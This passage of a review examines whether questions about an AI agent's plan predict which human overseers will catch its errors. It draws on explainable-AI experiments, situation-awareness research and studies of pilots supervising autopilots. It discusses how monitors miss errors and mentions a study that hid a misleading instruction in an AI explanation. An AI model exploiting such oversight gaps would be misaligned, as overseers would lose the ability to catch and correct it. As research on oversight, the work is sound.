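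They suggested two reasons for the difference between the experiments. One was information overload, since the coefficients on the screen might have drawn attention away from the odd layout. The other was anchoring, in which estimates drift toward a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's price stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimates. Those who could simulate the model well would have had a guess near $1.5 million in front of them. Those shown a black-box model guessed lower, because they wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout.

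The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and removed the guessing step, which also removed that anchor. When shown the odd apartments, half of the participants saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table gives people's average estimates.

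| Presentation | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Clear, with message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, with message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the bad prices (p < 0.001 for both apartments). With the message, the gap vanished for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one (p = 0.101). Nobody had made a guess, so anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation.

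The case for overload is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. The message told people which feature was odd and asked them to adjust for it, so it would probably have helped whatever the reason for their mistake. The clear two-feature model also adds only three numbers to the screen, which is not much extra information. The formula may instead have made the price look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each is at least a reason for a high price. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) provides some support for this, though with a different kind of explanation. In that study, the more convincing people found an explanation of a language model's answer, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record what people looked at or how they reasoned, so their data can't show why people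 made the mistake.

Extra information can also help. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people worked with an AI that recommended trajectories for missions. Seeing more of the information behind the recommendations increased their workload, but it also made them less likely to over-rely on the AI and improved the team's performance when the AI was unreliable. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) found that information about the task's context especially helped people see the AI's limits. In both studies, the helpful information was about the situation, like the red message, rather than about the model, like the coefficients. An overseer may similarly gain more from seeing which two databases the agent compared than from a full account of how it compares them.

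Even with the message, the average estimate for the larger apartment was $1.27 million, almost twice what apartment 11 had sold for. Perhaps some people noticed the problem and adjusted too little, while others ignored the message. These two groups can't be told apart from the averages, but the difference matters for oversight because an overseer who notices that a record count looks wrong can halt the transfer without knowing the right count.

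### Whether good prediction caused the missed errors

The results for the eight-feature models suggest that predicting a model well does not in itself make people worse at catching its mistakes. The group that simulated best was among those that corrected least, but people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst simulators in the experiment. If skill at prediction were the problem, they should have corrected apartment 12 best. Instead, people who saw the clear models, taken together, did worse than those who saw the black boxes.

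The main test pooled the two clear models, so it doesn't establish a gap for the eight-feature model alone. The tables in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' 2018 version imply that the gap ran in the same direction for both models. But for one of them it was only about $14,000, which could easily be chance, and it isn't clear from the tables which one. The second experiment's figures suggest the same pattern somewhat more strongly.

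The number of features strongly affected how well people simulated the model (F = 119.54) but had no significant effect on how far they corrected the model's price for apartment 12 (F = 1.13, p = 0.29). In the second experiment, its effect on correction was barely significant (p = 0.045). If skill at prediction strongly influenced correction in either direction, changing that skill so much should have had a clearer effect. Something about seeing the coefficients, whether overload or false reassurance, is a better explanation for the worse correction.

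These comparisons are all between groups, but a test for overseers has to distinguish between individuals. Group averages can't show whether the people who simulated a model well were the ones who missed its mistake. Within each group, the best simulators might have read the numbers most carefully and also been the most likely to notice the third bathroom. The clear groups could still have done worse on average if the coefficients distracted everyone in them.

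People who see the same explanations can still differ a great deal in how well they predict an AI's decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants who received fully correct explanations averaged 69 percent accuracy, but few scored near that average. Some reached high accuracy and others stayed close to guessing, for reasons that remain unclear. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well any particular person predicts.

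The apartment paper does not report the correlation between how well each person simulated the model and how far they corrected its mistakes. Someone could calculate it from the study's public GitHub repository, which contains the data and code behind all the published figures and tests. In the first two experiments, almost 1,600 people guessed a model's prices and then responded to its mistakes. The correlation should be calculated separately for each of the four presentations. The simulation score should come only from the ten ordinary apartments, because a person's guess for apartment 12 may itself have acted as an anchor.

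One or two odd apartments measure a person's ability to correct errors only roughly, so such a correlation would look weaker than it really is. General ability could also produce a correlation on its own. Even so, this would be the most direct evidence these experiments could offer on predictive validity, and it would take an afternoon's work. Researchers seldom collect both scores from the same people, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes tests of simulation and tests of error detection as separate lines of work.

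### Predicting a fault without being surprised by it

A more general reason to doubt that good predictors make good overseers is that someone who can predict a system perfectly can also predict its faults, so the faults don't surprise them. For example, someone who knows the two-feature formula by heart can work out that the model will price apartment 12 at $1.5 million, and won't be surprised when it does. If people notice errors mainly by being surprised, practice at answering will-questions could make them less alert.

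The black-box groups guessed too low when predicting the model's price for apartment 12 because they expected a more reasonable price. That mistake may have helped them notice that something was wrong when they saw the model's actual price of $1.5 million.

The same thing could happen with the clinic's transfer. Suppose the agent always takes its 200 sampled records from the top of the table, where last year's appointments are. An overseer who knows this predicts that all 200 will match, and they do. The prediction gets a perfect score, although nobody has checked any future appointments.

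This argument shows that accurate will-answers aren't enough, but it doesn't show that they do harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the coefficients that the models would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed apartment 12 accordingly. Being able to predict the models helped them find this fault because they also had their own opinion of what a third bathroom is worth in a small apartment. Someone without such an opinion can do the same arithmetic and see nothing wrong with the result.

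*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) used a model that answers questions about pictures, and tested separately whether people could predict its answers and its failures. The explanations tested there helped with neither. In the clinic example, a tester could similarly ask the overseer directly when the comparison would pass even though records were missing. An overseer who had only memorised the agent's routine would find that hard to answer.

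### What the experiments leave open about should-questions

Questions about what the agent should do seem to avoid the problem, because a bad configuration changes only what the agent will do. An overseer who knows that the sample should include future appointments can check the run against that knowledge, however predictable the run is.

The third apartment experiment fits this reply. People who estimated the price themselves before seeing the model corrected its mistakes equally well whether it was clear or a black box. Their estimates were the closest these experiments came to answers to a should-question, but the resemblance is limited because an apartment's selling price is a fact about the market, not about anyone's purpose. The researchers also didn't examine whether the people with the best first estimates made the best corrections. Asking for an estimate may have made everyone more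 attentive without the estimates indicating who would catch a mistake.

A pilot for that experiment also suggests that should-answers can come to reflect a system's faults. In the pilot, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction for it, but they had already seen its predictions for earlier apartments. Those with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates that were closer to the model's price than other people's were (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers suspected that these people had begun to price apartments using the model's coefficients. That is useful when the model is right, but someone who has come to believe that every bathroom is worth $350,000 will give the same answer to both kinds of question about apartment 12.

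An overseer who reads the agent's plan before thinking about the task could be influenced in the same way, and come to believe that 200 matching records are what a safe transfer requires. Asking the should-questions before showing the plan might prevent this. These experiments didn't test that, or whether an answer given at approval still helps later. In the third experiment, each person's first estimate was on the screen beside the model's price, while an overseer may have to remember for hours what the sample was supposed to include.

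## The nutrition experiments: equal prediction, unequal detection of AI errors

In the first two apartment experiments, the same people predicted a model's prices and then responded to its mistakes. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave these jobs to different people. One group predicted what an AI would decide about plates of food, and another made the decisions themselves with the AI's help. The first group predicted the AI equally well with either of two kinds of explanation, but the second group was much worse at rejecting its wrong advice with one kind than with the other.

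### Two tasks with the same 24 plates

Every participant saw photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers made the AI wrong on six of the plates.

Explanations by example showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar, and left people to work out what they had in common. Explanations by ingredient listed the main foods that the AI recognised on the plate. Either kind could reveal a mistake. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' examples, the "similar" plates showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the AI listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets. People who had explanations saw 12 plates with each kind, including three that the AI got wrong.

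In the prediction task, 183 people saw each plate with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content for themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation and an explanation, 19 had only the recommendation, and 18 had no help.

| Average accuracy | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI, all plates | 64% | 64% |
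| Predicting the AI, plates with a wrong explanation | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding, when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding, when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Only the difference in the last row was significant (p = 0.01). The decision was yes or no, so anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation got the right answer. With examples, people rejected 63 percent of the wrong recommendations and 22 percent of the right ones. With ingredients, they rejected 48 and 19 percent. So the examples seem to have helped people tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and not just made them more suspicious of the AI. Out of three AI mistakes, people caught on average a little less than half a mistake more with examples than with ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost identical set-ups and found the same main results, but they don't give the figures.

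People's opinions of the explanations also reversed between the tasks. Among the predictors, 58 percent trusted the AI more when it gave examples, and 62 percent preferred that version. Among those making decisions, 65 percent trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63 percent preferred that version, even though they missed more of the AI's mistakes with it.

Buçinca and colleagues report accuracy on the AI's mistakes only for people who had explanations, so the gap could mean that examples helped, that ingredient lists did harm, or both. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 26 people guess strangers' incomes or professions, first alone and then with an AI. When the AI was wrong, explanations that weighted individual features made people less accurate than they had been alone, clearly for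 professions and less clearly for incomes, while explanations by example left their accuracy about the same. This suggests that feature explanations, such as the ingredient lists, did the harm, but the sample was small, and some earlier researchers had found examples to be worse than feature explanations. The examples in the 2023 study also came with the true answers, so people could see when the AI had been wrong about similar cases.

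### How much the prediction scores measured

The equal prediction scores are weaker evidence than they look. The predictors could see each plate's true fat content, and the AI was right about 75 percent of the plates. A predictor who ignored the explanations and always predicted the true answer would therefore have scored 75 percent, well above the average of 64 percent. Hase and Bansal's choice of cases had prevented this strategy from working.

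The plates with wrong explanations are a better test, because participants who gave the true answer for these plates would have predicted incorrectly. Accuracy on these plates was also almost the same for the two kinds of explanation, at 40 and 41 percent.

After each plate, the predictors also said whether the AI had used appropriate examples or ingredients. When it hadn't, 47 percent still approved of the examples and 50 percent of the ingredients, again with no significant difference. Although this question was about the AI's errors, it didn't reveal the gap that appeared in the decision task. Asking overseers about errors instead of predictions may therefore not be enough to make a test realistic, because people know what to check once they are asked directly.

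### Forced attention

Buçinca and colleagues think that attention explains the difference. Predicting the AI from an explanation requires studying the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. The predictors rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding than the examples. The researchers suspect that people making decisions avoided this effort and relied on the AI instead. These people may also have judged the AI more competent because its explanations took more effort to understand.

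This account is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure attention, and the two tasks differed in other ways. Only the people making decisions saw a recommendation, and only the predictors saw the true fat content. Better evidence comes from experiments that kept the explanation the same and changed only the need to use it.

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) had people choose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Some choices came with a recommendation and a short explanation, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat. The advice improved people's choices, but they didn't learn from it. On later questions about the same facts, they did no better than on facts for which they had only been told whether their answers were correct.

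In another experiment, people saw the explanation but no recommendation, so they had to work out the answer themselves, and this time they did learn. On a scale where 1 would mean correcting every earlier mistake, their average learning score was 0.34, compared with 0.14 for facts they had seen without an explanation. Gajos and Mamykina found the same in a replication. People showed no such learning when they chose an answer before seeing the recommendation and explanation. The AI was always right in these experiments, so we can't tell from them whether closer attention would have helped anyone catch a mistake.

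People also pay less attention when an AI agrees with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) studied 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Each person made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 percent of cases, and they took about half as long over their final prediction when the AI agreed with their first one.

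Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to pick the incorrect answer. 87 percent of the people who received it didn't follow it. The AI had agreed with the first choice of every one of these people, and the case was the easiest in the set. Skipping the explanation wasn't unreasonable, since people who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who took over 20 seconds. But skipping it would be a serious problem in the clinic's self-comparison, where the overseer expects a pass and sees one in the log.

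One remedy is to make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that sometimes went over a wall by mistake. People relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake more obvious, for example by turning blue where the AI crossed the wall. Similarly, the clinic's log could highlight the result when both databases have the same name.

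### How questions change the person answering

Buçinca and colleagues also ran the decision task in person with 11 people, mostly graduate students, who thought aloud as they worked. The researchers expected these people to resemble the online group that had made decisions. Instead, eight of the 11 preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, much like the people in the prediction task. Many said the examples made errors easier to spot, yet participants agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they had examples, the reverse of the online result.

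One participant checked the ingredients listed for a cake before accepting the AI's answer, reasoning that nuts and dairy are both high in fat. To observe people's thinking, Buçinca and colleagues had them speak aloud, but they suspect that this made people study explanations they would otherwise have skipped.

Eleven people are too few to establish this. Even if people in general had no preference, eight or more out of 11 would choose the examples about 11 percent of the time. Graduate students in a laboratory may also differ from paid online workers. Speaking one's thoughts may not have much effect either. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which ordinary thinking aloud did not change performance, but asking people for more, such as explanations of their thinking, improved it.

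A step-failure question also makes the overseer work through a situation they might never have considered, rather than just report passing thoughts. It is therefore likely to change how they think about the plan, even if Buçinca and colleagues are wrong about their 11 participants. Someone who approved the clinic plan without asking what the backup was for will probably know after answering a question about its failure. Some researchers ask reviewers questions for this reason. But a tester who wants to know how well overseers usually understand their plans will overestimate their understanding, because the questions have taught them something.

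Questions can also make people perform worse. In an experiment that Double and Birney describe, older adults solved reasoning puzzles, and some rated their confidence after each answer. Giving the ratings improved performance among people who had started out confident in their reasoning and worsened it among those who hadn't, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. A test might therefore make one overseer more alert and lead another to doubt a correct suspicion. To measure such effects, a tester would have to give the questions to only some overseers and compare how many deviations each group catches.

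### What people can do and what they will do

In the nutrition experiments, different people did the prediction and error-catching tasks, so no one's prediction score can be compared with their own success at catching errors. As with the apartments, the group averages don't show whether the best predictors would also have rejected the most bad advice.

The decisions were also quick and unrelated to one another. The whole decision task took about ten minutes, and the AI was wrong about one plate in four. An overseer may watch a single plan for hours and see no deviation. That could make attention a bigger problem than it was with the plates, but the overseer also has more at stake and more time to look.

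Two tests of understanding can give different results for the same person. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 23 of the participants given fully correct explanations predicted at least 16 of an AI's 20 decisions. Only 12 of them could describe the rule the AI used, while nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, and others may have learned to use the explanations without understanding the AI.

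The best evidence about how being watched affects the same person comes from a study of office work that did not involve AI. In *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007), 138 students looked up computer prices on two retailers' websites for 90 minutes. About halfway through, an experimenter came in and watched for five minutes. The students spent 82 percent of those five minutes on the task, compared with 70 percent of their time before the visit and 59 percent after it.

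Students who worked best while watched also tended to work best alone, with correlations of 0.65 for the period before the visit and 0.49 for the period after it. A knowledge test they took beforehand correlated at 0.50 with their performance under observation, but only at 0.33 and 0.25 with their performance alone. Looking up prices is very different from noticing errors, so these numbers don't carry over to overseers. But they show how a test can predict fairly well what people do when they have to concentrate, and less well what they do the rest of the time.

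A test before approval is likely to have the same weakness, because it measures what overseers can do when a question makes them pay attention. A low score is still useful, because an overseer who can't say what the comparison is for, even when asked, probably won't notice during the run that it read the wrong database. A high score is less informative, since even an overseer who explained the comparison perfectly before approving the plan may still accept "comparison passed" without checking further.

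## Questions asked during simulations, and how well the answers track performance

A tester can avoid part of this problem by questioning people while they work, when they are paying only their usual amount of attention. Researchers have done this for decades with pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers and medical staff, mostly in simulators. They have also compared the answers with how well the same people did the job, a comparison the apartment and nutrition papers don't include.

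These questions measure situation awareness, roughly a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley proposed the usual definition in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving the things that matter, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. For example, if the clinic's log names the same database twice, an overseer has to notice that the name is repeated, understand that the comparison proved nothing, and foresee that the staff will soon be working in an unchecked system.

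Projection is a form of prediction, and questions about it concern what will happen. The definition doesn't cover what *should* happen, so research on situation awareness offers little direct evidence about questions of that kind.

### Freezing the simulation, or asking while it runs

Endsley also devised the most widely used test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks about the situation. The score is the share of correct answers. The main alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the work continues, the displays stay on, and the researcher times the answers.

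Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried both SAGAT and SPAM on 12 air traffic control instructors with an average of almost 19 years in the profession. Each instructor handled simulated traffic for half an hour and answered six two-choice questions. Three were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and three about the future, such as whether two aircraft would get in each other's way. For SAGAT, a laptop beeped, the traffic froze, and the controller turned away from the radar screen to answer. For SPAM, the researchers phoned the controller and read out the question. Controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and about four more to answer.

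People get credit under SPAM for knowing where to find information, so a controller doesn't need to memorise an aircraft's call sign if they can quickly find it on the screen. This suits overseers, who normally have the log in front of them. But a fast, correct answer doesn't show that the overseer had noticed the fact before being asked.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) covers 243 studies that used these methods. It examines, among other things, each measure's sensitivity, meaning how often the measure detected a difference that researchers had expected, such as one between a good display and a bad one. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used it as Endsley recommends, and in 85.5 percent of all 152 SAGAT studies. The figure was 64 percent for SPAM and 73 percent for other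 questions asked during the work.

SPAM also interfered with people's work or added to their workload in six of the 15 studies that checked for this. Endsley found no such harm from SAGAT, but SAGAT requires freezing the task to ask questions, which isn't possible during a real transfer of patient records.

A tester deciding who may approve plans mainly needs to know how well the scores predict performance, while sensitivity matters for choosing between two displays.

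### From "equally predictive" to a correlation of 0.26

Endsley concluded that SAGAT was highly predictive of performance and that SPAM was equally predictive. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected to Endsley's method, which gave a paper the full score for predictiveness if any one of its correlations between awareness and performance was positive and statistically significant, however many others weren't.

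Most papers reported several correlations and needed only one to be significant for full marks, so full marks were easy to get. The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation were 0.29, each result would have a 41 percent chance of being significant, and the chance of at least one significant result in three would be 1 − 0.59³, or 79 percent. A paper with ten correlations would be almost certain to get full marks.

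Endsley also averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations, which gave about 0.46. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the same papers, the average fell to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because in 14 of the papers they found another 139 results that the researchers had evidently tested but had left out or described only as not significant.

Endsley's defence, a reasonable one, was that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. Knowing what the clinic's comparison is for should help an overseer catch the self-comparison, but there is no reason to expect it to help with a backup deleted too early. The mistake was to judge relevance by whether the correlation was significant, which guarantees a favourable answer. A tester can avoid this by writing down in advance which question's answers should predict which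 kind of error.

The critique covered only papers that Endsley had chosen. In a broader meta-analysis, Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers, which used ten measures of situation awareness. The average correlation between situation awareness and performance was 0.26, and the plausible range for an individual result was −0.15 to 0.60. Much of this variation was beyond the scatter expected from small samples, and the researchers couldn't explain it.

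Newer reviews haven't overturned this result. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found a moderate positive link between situation awareness and task performance. In *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), Moens, Lydon, Cucurachi and colleagues examined 14 earlier reviews and recommended SAGAT as the best current method. They found more evidence of validity for it than for any of the other 37 tools they identified, but that evidence came mainly from Endsley's own reviews.

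Recommending SAGAT is consistent with an average correlation of 0.26, because the best available measure can still be a weak predictor. That average is only a rough guide to how well a test for overseers would predict performance. Overseers would be tested before the work rather than during it, which probably weakens the correlation, but they would be asked about a plan's purpose, which changes less from minute to minute than an aircraft's position.

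### What 0.26 means for a pass mark

Suppose a company lets people approve plans only if they score in the top half on a test, and the test's correlation with performance is *r*. If both sets of scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, then:

share of passers who perform above the median = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The formula comes from representing people as points scattered evenly in every direction around a centre. Test scores increase along one line through the centre and performance along another, and the cosine of the angle between the lines is *r*. The people above the median on both measures fill a wedge. With no correlation, the lines are at right angles and the wedge is a quarter of the circle, so it contains half of those who passed. As the angle between the lines shrinks, the wedge widens toward half the circle.

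| Correlation | Where the figure comes from | Passers who perform above the median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | Bottom of Bakdash's plausible range | 45% |
| 0 | No relation | 50% |
| 0.26 | Bakdash's average | 58% |
| 0.46 | Average of Endsley's selected results | 65% |
| 0.60 | Top of Bakdash's plausible range | 70% |

If 50 of 100 candidates passed a test whose scores had a correlation of 0.26 with performance, 29 of those 50 would perform above the median, compared with 25 if they were chosen at random. The other 21 above-median performers would fail the test.

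With a stricter pass mark, the candidates who pass are more likely to perform well, but the company has to reject more people. If only the top tenth pass, about 68 percent of them will perform above the median. Failing only the lowest tenth means rejecting far fewer people, and about 68 percent of those rejected would have performed below the median.

An extra point on the test may be worth less at higher scores, which these figures don't take into account. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, studied 39 fighter pilots who flew simulated battles in teams of four. After each battle, the researchers interviewed the pilots about what they had known at critical moments and compared the answers with recordings. Teams with more accurate awareness did better on some measures of kills and losses, but the benefit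 shrank as accuracy increased.

If overseers are like the pilots Mansikka and colleagues studied, a test could be fairly good at finding people who understand very little but poor at ranking everyone else, which would favour a low pass mark. The analogy is loose because the study measured the awareness of whole teams, and the pilots already knew how the battle had gone when they answered.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

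Defenders of situation awareness can reply that a correlation of 0.26 understates the real connection, because both measures contain a lot of luck. With six two-choice questions, for instance, someone who guesses every answer will get three right on average and sometimes five. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between people. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without the luck:

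corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the performance measure)

If both reliabilities are 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.26 / 0.5, or 0.52. A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for tests like these. In one study of nursing students that Moens and colleagues cover, reliability estimates for SAGAT ranged from 0.37 to 0.72.

The reply is a good one if the question is whether understanding a situation matters for performance. It is less useful to someone who wants to screen overseers with a short test, because people pass or fail on the scores they actually get, which are partly luck. The company can reasonably correct for luck in the performance measure, since it cares about how good its overseers really are. That correction alone gives a correlation of 0.26 / √0.5, or 0.37, and 62 percent of those who passed would truly be in the better half.

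Asking more questions reduces the role of luck in the test. By another standard formula, four times as many questions of the same quality would raise the test's reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. The correlation with true performance would then be about 0.47, and 65 percent of those who passed would be in the better half. Even a perfectly reliable test would raise that share to only 67 percent. For the clinic plan, quadrupling the number of questions might mean asking 24 instead of six, and many of them would overlap.

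There is some evidence that scores from longer tests track performance better. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) lists earlier correlations between SAGAT scores and performance. One of the more convincing is 0.44, from a driving simulator study in which 190 people tried to avoid crashes. De Winter and colleagues suggest that the correlation was so high because each person's scores were averaged over at least 84 trials.

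In a study of 89 people, SAGAT scores didn't improve predictions of air traffic control performance once the researchers had accounted for ordinary psychological tests, including tests of mental ability. A longer SAGAT test wouldn't solve this problem. If the same is true of overseers, a company could get much of the benefit from a general aptitude test with no questions about the plan.

### Questions about the future, and errors as the outcome

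Most of these studies measured general performance rather than error detection. Durso and colleagues' study is especially useful because it separated questions about the present from questions about the future and also planted errors for the same controllers to find. The errors were in two further scenarios, and the researchers scored four in each. Pilots read instructions back incorrectly or didn't follow them, and in one scenario a colleague entered the wrong route in the computer.

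These very experienced controllers noticed only about half of the errors. Their answers to questions about the future did not predict how many they would notice. In the scenario where they worked alone, no measure of situation awareness predicted this. In the scenario where they worked with a colleague, controllers who had answered more SAGAT questions about the present found somewhat more errors (p < 0.08). Controllers who had taken longer to pick up the telephone for SPAM also found somewhat more (p < 0.03), perhaps because they were reluctant to take their attention off the traffic.

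Controllers' answers to the SAGAT questions about the future did predict their efficiency. When each scenario ended, an expert counted the actions still needed to get every aircraft safely out of the controller's area. Four controllers did well on the questions about the present but badly on those about the future, and they left an average of 24 actions. Two had the opposite pattern and left eight.

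These results are only suggestive, because the study had just 12 people and three questions of each kind. The statistical procedure also accepted any predictor with p below 0.15, so some of the links are probably due to chance. People who found more errors in one of the two scenarios didn't tend to find more in the other (the correlation was −0.18). A count out of four is evidently a poor measure of someone's skill at finding errors, and a tester would learn very little by checking a set of questions against so few errors.

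Still, Durso and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Evidence of an error may be visible now even if its consequences come later. The two identical database names are already in the clinic's log, and an overseer thinking about the coming switch may miss them. But thinking ahead does help an overseer decide which lines of the log to read carefully.

De Winter and colleagues tested detection with a larger group but a much simpler task. They had 86 students watch six dials and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a marked line. After each of seven 90-second videos, the screen went blank and the students drew where the pointers had been. They put 58 percent of the pointers on the correct side of the line, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The students' scores on the drawings correlated at 0.20 with the share of crossings they had detected.

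The students also predicted which dial they would respond to next. They were right 17.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. The pointers moved at random, so there was little to understand, and this isn't a fair test of prediction questions. The steps of a plan have reasons, and someone who knows those reasons can use them to make predictions.

Performance correlated much more strongly with where the students looked than with their answers. The share of crossings during which a student was looking at the right dial had a correlation of 0.78 with the share detected. Some of that is built into the task, since it is hard to see a pointer cross a line without looking at it. But it suggests that a record of which parts of the log an overseer opened might be a better predictor than their answers of whether they will catch an error.

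Prediction questions have done well where the outcome was itself a kind of prediction. De Winter and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.56 between SAGAT scores and a test of how well drivers anticipate hazards. The researchers who reported it expected a higher correlation if all the questions had been about projection. De Winter and colleagues object that the strong correlation is unsurprising, because asking people what will happen next is nearly the same as testing whether they anticipate hazards.

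### Skill that doesn't show up in answers

Answers can also be a poor guide because people know how to do things that they can't explain. Drivers who change gear without thinking might struggle to describe the movements in order. In a 1984 paper, the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent demonstrated this with simulated systems, such as a sugar factory whose output people tried to hold at a target by changing the size of the workforce. Practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it. Instruction in how the system worked improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk aloud as they worked.

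Later researchers questioned whether this showed a separate, unspoken kind of knowledge. In 1995, Axel Buchner, Joachim Funke and Berry pointed out that people who control a system well keep it near the target, so they see fewer of its other states and have less experience to help them answer questions about those states. Similarly, an overseer who has watched a hundred smooth transfers may recognize a normal log at a glance but be unable to say what should happen when the backup fails, because they have never seen one fail.

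That overseer might score low on step-failure questions and still be good at noticing that something looks odd. This is less of a worry for a new plan that will run only once, since nobody has had the chance to practise on it. The result for instruction is more troubling for a company that requires overseers to pass a test. The company will be tempted to teach them the answers, and Berry and Broadbent's participants gave better answers after instruction without getting better at the task.

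## Airline pilots asked what the autopilot will do next

Airline pilots supervise automation. They enter a flight plan, the autopilot carries it out, and they have to notice if the flight departs from the plan. Researchers have asked pilots what the system will do next and what it will do if a part fails. They have also planted faults in simulated flights to see whether pilots notice.

The flight management system is the computer that holds the plan. Pilots type in a route with altitudes and speeds, and the system can fly the aircraft along it for most of the flight. They can also dial a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, into a separate panel. A mode is a setting that determines which targets the system follows and how. For example, one mode follows the programmed descent, while another just takes the aircraft to the altitude on the panel. Short codes on the main flight display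 show which modes are active. The system also changes modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude.

Pilots can easily but mistakenly expect one autopilot mode to do what another does. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes a Boeing 757 captain whose first officer selected an altitude of 6,100 feet and a mode called flight level change. As the descent began, the captain was checking the programming of the flight management system. The approach had a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet at one point, but this mode did not keep the aircraft from going below it. The aircraft had descended to about 9,400 feet before reaching that point.

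### A flight with questions built in

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which took about an hour. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. Sarter and Woods built some events into the flight and asked the pilots about others that there was no time to simulate. They asked most of the questions in quiet moments, with the simulation running and the displays on, as in SPAM.

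One of these was a step-failure question. They asked whether the aircraft would still level off at its target altitude if the autothrottles, which control engine power automatically, stopped working during a descent. They also asked what would happen to its speed and what the pilot would do about it. The autopilot can level an aircraft by raising its nose, but if the engines are idling, the aircraft will then slow down until someone adds power. To work this out, a pilot must know which part of the system does which job.

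Before another question, the instructor pulled on the control column during a simulated climb. This replaced the active mode with one that kept the aircraft climbing at the rate the pull had set. The pilot then had to say whether the aircraft would still level off at the altitude selected earlier.

Sarter and Woods don't give separate results for either question. Neither question is on their list of tasks that gave more than 14 pilots trouble, so presumably at least six pilots coped with each.

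Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottles push the engines toward takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottles, the throttles will advance again. Sixteen of the pilots didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottles. When Sarter and Woods asked directly whether they would also do that, three realised that they had forgotten and two weren't sure. The other four pilots had answered correctly straight away, but one of them thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

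The wording of the question therefore mattered a lot. The three pilots who remembered when prompted had what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge, which people can recite but don't use when they need it. A tester who asks an overseer "Should the transfer wait for the backup?" will give credit for inert knowledge, so an open question about a failed backup is a better test.

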